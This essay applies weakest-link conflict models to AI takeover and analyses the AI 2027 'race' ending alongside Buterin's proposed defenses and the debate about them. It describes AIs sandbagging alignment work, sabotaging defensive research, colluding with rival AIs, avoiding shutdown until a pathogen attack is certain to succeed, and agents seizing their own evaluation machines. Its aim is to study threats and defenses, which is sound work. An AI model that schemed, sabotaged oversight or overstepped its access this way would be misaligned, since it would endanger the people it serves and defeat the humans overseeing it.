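In Hirshleifer's example the threat is the sea, which doesn't respond to what the landowners do. Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) analyses a contest with an attacker that does respond. The defender has to hold all n fronts, while the attacker needs to win only one.

In the model described in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey of such contests by Kovenock and Roberson (2010), both sides choose at the same time how much to spend on each front, and neither recovers what it spends. If the attacker spends *a* on a front and the defender spends *d*, the defender holds that front with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), so spending more improves a side's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Holding every front is worth *D* to the defender, and winning at least one is worth *A* to the attacker.

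An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither side could improve by changing its own plan alone. At that point, one more dollar on any front must bring each side exactly one dollar of expected benefit. Let h be the probability that the defender holds a given front. For the two sides, the conditions are

defender: D hⁿ⁻¹ a/(a + d)² = 1

attacker: A hⁿ⁻¹ d/(a + d)² = 1

The factor hⁿ⁻¹ appears because a front matters only if the defender holds all the others. Dividing one equation by the other gives d/a = D/A, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. The defender then holds each front with probability h = D/(A + D), and all of them with probability hⁿ. After subtracting its spending, it expects to gain

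hⁿ⁺¹ (D − (n − 1)A)

which is positive only if D is more than n − 1 times A. The table shows what happens when the defender has ten times as much at stake as the attacker, with money measured in units of A.

| Fronts | Chance of holding all of them | Defender's total spending | Defender's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.83 | 8.26 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.50 | 6.76 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.82 | 3.39 |
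| 10 | 39% | 3.50 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 35% | 3.50 | 0 |

With more than 11 fronts, a defender that always fought would spend more than its chance of winning was worth. But it can't always surrender, because the attacker would then spend next to nothing and the defender could win cheaply by fighting. It therefore fights some of the time and otherwise spends nothing. Extending the calculation to 21 fronts gives a defender that fights half the time and holds every front 18 percent of the time. Clark and Konrad find that the defender's expected gain is zero whenever the number of fronts is large, even if it has an advantage on each one.

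This result is the closest thing in economics to a proof of the weakest-link argument, but it doesn't show that partial defense has no effect. With 11 fronts, a defender that fights still holds all of them 35 percent of the time, and its net gain is zero only because it spends as much as that chance is worth.

Surrendering to save money also makes sense only if the defender can use the savings afterward. A company that abandons an indefensible market can spend its budget on something else, but a government that lost control of the country to an AI would probably lose its savings too. If money is worth nothing after a defeat, the defender should count its costs only in the cases where it wins, and some spending is always better than none. The government might still drop one program for a better one, but it wouldn't gain by giving up altogether.

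The defender's odds in the contest are less encouraging. If an AI needs only a tenth of the resources the defender needs for the same effort, this has the same effect as giving the AI ten times as much at stake. The two sides in the example would then be evenly matched, and with five fronts the defender would fight only a quarter of the time and hold all five about 8 percent of the time. A defender that never surrendered would do better, but still poorly.

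Cutting the number of fronts from five to two, perhaps by finding one measure that covers several, raises the defender's chance of success from 62 to 83 percent and nearly halves its spending.

Kovenock and Roberson also describe a version in which whoever spends more on a front is certain to win it. The attacker then attacks at most one front, chosen at random because the defender could concentrate on a predictable target, and varies how much it spends there. When the defender's stake is at least n times the attacker's, where n is the number of fronts, the attacker sometimes doesn't attack at all. With five fronts and a defender that has ten times as much at stake, the attacker attacks only half the time, and the defender holds every front 75 percent of the time.

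In both versions, the defender's stake must exceed the attacker's by a factor of roughly the number of fronts, and the defender protects equal fronts equally. Arce and colleagues add suicide attacks, which deliver more force than the same money would buy by other means, and show how quickly a new tactic can use up the defender's advantage. If a tactic doubled the attacker's force for a given cost, a defender with ten times as much at stake as the attacker could comfortably cover fewer than five fronts, instead of fewer than ten. An AI that invented a cheaper method of attack would have a similar effect.

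Real people don't follow these equations exactly. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, had volunteers play both versions in an experiment. In the first version, the equations predict that attackers will spread their spending over every front, but many chose a single front at random. An earlier paper on the experiment, also called *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, reports that attackers did this almost 45 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent in the version where the bigger spender always wins. A defender who expected an attack on every front might therefore face an attack on a single front, without knowing which one.

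In both versions, the defender can only protect fronts. It can't look for the attacker, cut off the attacker's money or guard a requirement that all the fronts share. Both are good models of a country that can only harden separate targets, but they probably understate what a country with more options could achieve.

### Waiting to see which link breaks

Companies often don't defend a route until somebody has attacked it. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue in *The iterated weakest link* that this can be sensible. In each round of their model, the attacker uses whichever link is cheapest to attack, if the attack is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of which link that is. It can pay for protection in advance (proactive defense) or wait for an attack and then protect the link that failed (reactive defense). Once that link is protected, the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

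Suppose a company has ten possible routes into its network, but criminals would find only two of them worth using. The company doesn't know which two. Closing a route costs $100,000, and each break-in costs $300,000. Closing all ten would cost $1 million. If the company waits for two break-ins and then closes those two routes, it loses $600,000 to the break-ins and spends $200,000 on closing the routes, for a total of $800,000. Waiting is cheaper because the company learns from the break-ins which two routes to close and doesn't pay to close the other eight.

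If each break-in cost more than $400,000, the company would do better to close all ten routes in advance. It would also stop waiting if it knew which two routes mattered, because it could close them for $200,000 and suffer no break-ins. The uncertainty therefore costs it $600,000. Böhme and Moore identify uncertainty about attacks as an important reason firms hold back from investing in security early, and they think their findings should make people reconsider some criticism of apparently lax security. If they are right, anything that helps firms learn where attacks will come from, such as sharing records of break-ins, gives them more reason to do so.

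Waiting makes sense only if the company survives to use what it learns. Suppose one break-in in a hundred would destroy the company, which is worth $100 million. That adds $1 million to the expected cost of every break-in, so waiting now costs about $2.8 million, and closing every route in advance is much cheaper. If the first successful attack is certain to be final, the defender never gets to use what it learns from it.

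A takeover would be final in this sense, but many attacks by AIs would not be. An AI that broke into a company or stole money without gaining lasting control would show defenders a route they had left open, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Defenders could learn a lot from weaker AIs in this way, provided they fixed what they found before a stronger one arrived. But weak AIs will mostly reveal the easiest routes. They may never try the one that a superintelligence would choose, and a superintelligence that could wait would have good reason to hide that route until it was ready to act.

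Tests can provide some of the same information without the losses, as when AISI's tests exposed the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy network. Such tests are harder to arrange for pathogens or persuasion, so defenders will probably have to protect those routes knowing less about where the gaps are.

A government could therefore respond to credit card fraud after it happens, since it can measure the losses and recover from them, but act in advance to guard against engineered pathogens and protect the systems that keep AIs under control. It should also keep some money in reserve for routes that nobody has thought of. A reserve is useful only against attacks that leave the government able to spend it, so the government should first fund defenses against the routes most likely to end in a takeover.

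## A worked case: the AI 2027 ending and the defenses proposed against it

Defenders need some picture of how a takeover would go to decide which routes to guard first. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending an AI kills nearly everybody. That July, Vitalik Buterin argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could build defenses that would make such an attack much less likely to succeed. Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and he and several other researchers answered it there.

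### What the AI controls before it attacks

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human and thinks at roughly 50 times human speed. Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it gives people about as much weight as most people give insects.

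OpenBrain's staff notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage those tasks. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. In 2028 the US military gives it a growing role, and the US and China set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories. By the end of that year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. DeepCent's AI, whose goals also conflict with people's, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with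 it. In 2029 the two governments replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. They think this ends an arms race, but the replacement is part of the deal between the AIs.

In mid-2030, Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, makes them lethal all at once, and sends drones after the few survivors.

By the time the AI releases the pathogens, it has met every requirement for lasting control. Robots can maintain its machines, and nobody is able or willing to switch it off. The takeover has therefore already happened, and the pathogens then cause human extinction. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the AI likewise waits until it has enough robots before it attacks.

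This makes the race ending a poor example of the first premise, that any one of several routes is enough. A pathogen released in 2027 would have killed the people Agent-5 still needed. The AI succeeds because one route, winning people's trust, helps it meet each requirement in turn. The AI Futures Project says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the scenario doesn't rely on irresistible persuasion.

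### Checking the arithmetic on disease

Buterin accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, though he expects progress to be slower. He objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

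He estimates that cleaner air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these give an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if the number falls below 1. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would bring it to between 0.67 and 1. The claim is therefore about right, with no margin at the upper end. A 10-fold reduction would bring the number only to between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread.

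Multiplying the factors also assumes that all three measures work everywhere people infect one another. If a tenth of transmission happened in places that none of them reached, measles with an R₀ of 18 would still spread at 18 × (0.9/18 + 0.1) = 2.7. Even with an R₀ of 12, the measures would have to cover about 97 percent of transmission to stop the spread. That would be hard to achieve, because cleaning a building's air helps least when people are face to face.

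The factor of 3 requires a test that recognizes the disease, but the scenario's pathogens are new and cause no symptoms at first. Without that factor, the reduction is only 6-fold. Buterin's answer is to sequence viruses in the environment continuously, which could reveal unknown genetic material. If this worked, it would do more than slow the spread, because the attack depends on going unnoticed until nearly everyone is infected.

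Pushing the number below 1 wouldn't make a release harmless. At 0.67, each person the AI infected directly would lead to about three infections in total, counting the first. To reach almost everybody, the AI would have to infect at least a third of the population directly. A terrorist group couldn't do that, but an AI with factories and robots on every continent might. Buterin acknowledges that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). He doubts that either would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

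### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin, like Carlini and colleagues, thinks attackers may have the advantage in computer security at first, but expects it to pass eventually to developers who search their own programs for bugs before release. He bases this partly on a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but that evidence deserves little weight because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool.

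He expects two kinds of flaw to survive. Some arise because people's intentions are too complicated to state precisely, and others remain in unimportant software because companies would rather add features. He says neither kind applies to the systems that keep people alive. He seems too confident about the first kind, since even formal verification only shows that a program meets its specification.

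His better argument is against people who expect superintelligence to be able to do nearly everything except defense. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than humans. If they can't write secure code for vital systems, he writes, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is persuasive about what the copies could do, but it doesn't show that they would want to do it.

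To defend against persuasion, he proposes giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Each person would then have the help of an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He admits that giving one to everybody in time would be difficult, but thinks reaching politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough. He would also like people to get their information from more varied sources.

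Such an analyst would be most useful against lies and manipulation, but Agent-5 gains much of its influence by giving excellent advice. It resorts to something like blackmail only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. So an analyst that checked each recommendation might correctly report that most were good.

### The defender's own weakest link

Buterin gives three preconditions for the defenses to work together:

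1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every other country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses.

The defenders need all three conditions to hold. If each holds independently with probability 0.8, all three hold only 51 percent of the time. The defense plan also has a weakest link, because the AI can win by breaking whichever condition is easiest to break.

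The conditions are fairly undemanding, however. The second fails only if the AI disables *every* other country's defenses. If it had a 90 percent chance of disabling any given country's defenses, and 20 countries had independent systems, it would disable them all 12 percent of the time. If all 20 used the same system, the figure would be 90 percent. Buterin similarly warns that governments might get lazy and all depend on one company, Palantir.

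Kokotajlo accepts the preconditions if success only means avoiding a sudden, total defeat. He replies that to win the war, even a France with a power grid that a superintelligence can't hack would have to beat the robots and drones that Consensus-1 had built in the world's two largest economies. The 12 percent is therefore the AI's chance of a sudden, total victory, and we can infer little from it about how long the surviving countries would last.

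Buterin argues that preventing a clean victory is still valuable, because a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This deterrent depends on how much the AI would lose if its attack failed. Suppose that Consensus-1 values total victory at 100, its present position at 90 and complete defeat at 0. If failure meant complete defeat, it should attack only if its chance of victory is above 90 percent. But if a failed attack would still leave it with a position worth 85, because the survivors couldn't do much in return, it should attack whenever its chance is above 33 percent.

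Deterrence therefore depends on what people could do to the AI after its attack failed. The scenario's Consensus-1 waits an unusually long time because it wants to be sure of winning, but it also grows stronger as it waits. Even if fear of failure stopped it from ever attacking, it would still control the world. If Buterin's argument is correct, the defenses could save billions of lives, but they would not undo the takeover.

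### Defenses built by untrusted AIs

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Kokotajlo's repost that a superintelligence's actual method would probably be better than any specific plan people can think of, so showing that one published plan might fail is not very reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection about unlisted routes. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would presumably agree, since AI 2027 likens their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Kokotajlo also has a gut feeling that events would be messier than the scenario, which they had to keep short and simple.

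Demski also points out that AIs would develop all the defensive technology, and that in the scenario the best AIs are allied against humanity. If a particular air filter or virus detector would stop the takeover, these AIs could design a poor version or not invent it at all. This objection is more damaging to Buterin's plan because it applies to every defense at once. The same AIs would write the secure code, run the local police robots and advise the politicians.

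Kokotajlo raises the same problem about Buterin's loyal analysts. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone until it is too late, and the only AIs strong enough to check Agent-5 belong to DeepCent. DeepCent's AIs are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust them anyway.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a trustworthy AI exists close to the frontier. If one does, each of Buterin's three preconditions has an independent 90 percent chance of holding. If none does, at least one precondition is sure to fail. The chance that all three hold is then 15 percent. Raising each 90 percent to 99 percent increases this only to 19 percent, while doubling the chance of a trustworthy AI increases it to 29 percent.

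Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, doubts that the AIs could sabotage defensive work without being detected. He suggests that OpenBrain ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again.

Kokotajlo answers with an analogy to OpenAI. He says that if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would be developing better ways to govern the company. They aren't, but this doesn't expose their lack of concern, because people disagree about what the company should be doing. An AI could likewise fund many defensive projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop it.

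Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, replies that OpenAI would probably respond to pressure from the US government and nearly all of civil society, and that OpenBrain's staff have that sort of power over their AI. Kokotajlo concedes that this is fair if the whole company distrusts the AI and wants the defenses. He had imagined that the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

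The scenario supports Kokotajlo on this point. OpenBrain noticed signs of sabotage in Agent-4's work, but the committee kept using Agent-4. Davidson's test might have given the worried researchers better evidence, but that evidence would still have had to change at least two votes to give them a majority. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, suggests that people may not need to build a trustworthy AI if they can find a reliable way to tell whether an existing one is aligned. The AIs would have to keep people from discovering such a method. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat smarter than people.

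Defensive tools can also arrive late without sabotage. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before it was needed. The example is a fair challenge to Buterin's hope that defenses will keep pace, though one missing product doesn't prove much.

### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence and a technology company could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, if they prepared for it. He expects power to be too concentrated for that, and fears that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI. But he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back more than three months.

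Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems fine, because building broad physical infrastructure takes years, and so does a takeover. The scenario's dates support him, since superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A friendly rival six months behind would have about two years to prepare.

But the leader could use its six months for lobbying and mergers, which don't require waiting for factories. A century passes inside the Agent-5 collective in the first half of 2028, and Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies spending that year buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors. A six-month lead might therefore matter little in a race to install air filters, but determine whether any independent company is left to install them. Davidson takes Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging AI companies into a single project.

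Having more AI companies would offer less protection if their AIs cooperated with one another. Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't side with people and expose the others. People can offer it contracts backed by courts, while an AI plotting to break the law would struggle to make credible promises. An AI that gained little from extra resources might also side with people for a modest payment.

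Finnveden supports offering such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubts that people would offer enough to AIs that wanted a lot, and expects that at some point people couldn't tell which AI to believe. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, adds that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful.

Having several AIs makes it more likely that at least one would side with people, but it helps less if they all tend to make the same choice. Demski points out that companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, which is a reason to expect similar choices.

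### The attack tree

For the race ending to happen, the AI needs everything in the left-hand column below. For each item, any one of the ways listed beside it may be enough.

| What the AI needs | Ways to get it (OR) | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shuts it down | Win trust, discredit critics, or become too useful to lose | Davidson thinks people might catch its sabotage |
| No friendly AI of similar strength opposes it | Absorb rivals, make a deal with them, or win before they catch up | Buterin assumes a rival exists, and Davidson thinks it could catch up |
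| Its machines run without people | Build robots | Nobody, though Davidson expects it to take years |
| People's defenses fail | Control local forces, hack the defenses, persuade people not to build them, or build them badly | Buterin disputes the first three ways, and Demski raises the fourth |
| A weapon reaches nearly everyone | Disease, drones or something unlisted | Buterin disputes disease, and Demski expects something unlisted |

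Buterin mostly disputes the last two rows, which the AI needs in order to kill everyone. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the first three, which would give lasting control to an AI with a robot army, even if it never used a pathogen. Both could be right, in which case people would survive under an AI they couldn't remove.

The second row looks the most valuable to fund. A friendly rival could also build trustworthy defenses, expose sabotage and help people carry out a shutdown, which would make the AI's task harder in three other rows.

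### What has happened since

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of AI 2027, the two governments locate about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. They let AIs reach the level of top human geniuses in the mid-2030s, then pause for years to work on alignment. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to people.

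These are mostly defenses aimed at the AI. But the plan also moves closer to Buterin's position. He had suggested a treaty on advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow dangerous AI, and he wanted no single AI to dominate. An interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the plan as spreading the technology's power widely. Finnveden's worry about collusion applies to using AIs to watch other AIs. The plan's main answer is to stop short of superintelligence because, as Astral Codex Ten admits, none of the plan's control methods would work on a true superintelligence.

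Kokotajlo had challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027 and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal analysts before Agent-5 can undermine them. In February 2026, Buterin again called for decentralized AI that people can verify, including models that run on users' machines with cryptographic proofs, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). Such proofs could show that a device was running a particular model, but not that the model was loyal.

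The evidence so far favors Buterin's assumption that several AIs will stay close in capability. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic completed the same AISI cyber range, and AISI estimated that freely downloadable models were four to six months behind the best. But Kokotajlo's prediction is about what happens once AIs speed up their own development, so a close race beforehand is only weak evidence against it.

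The second precondition, that an AI can't hack everyone's defenses, looks less likely to hold in the short term. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a campaigner's article, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The quotation is second-hand and doesn't explain the conditions of the test. It is also compatible with Buterin's view, since he expects attackers to do well until defenders have had time to use the same tools.

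The same article reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both. This suggests that a government can still shut off a leading model, and that a country relying on American AI for its defenses could suddenly lose them. That is a problem for a plan that needs many countries to defend themselves.

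The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the fear of collusion. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares it to a takeover attempt, because OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. He adds that they lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't treat humans as obstacles. The agents all came from one company, so the case is little evidence of whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also reports that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. That weakens Davidson's suggestion that a company could train its AI to stop sabotaging defensive work.

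It is harder to judge whether people would keep trusting an AI after such warnings, as OpenBrain's committee did. Meta's AI chief has publicly opposed a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, so at least one company leader rejects the step the race ending depends on. Anthropic kept Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. But withholding a model from the public doesn't stop a company from using it internally, and the scenario's committee was voting on whether OpenBrain could keep using Agent-4 that way.
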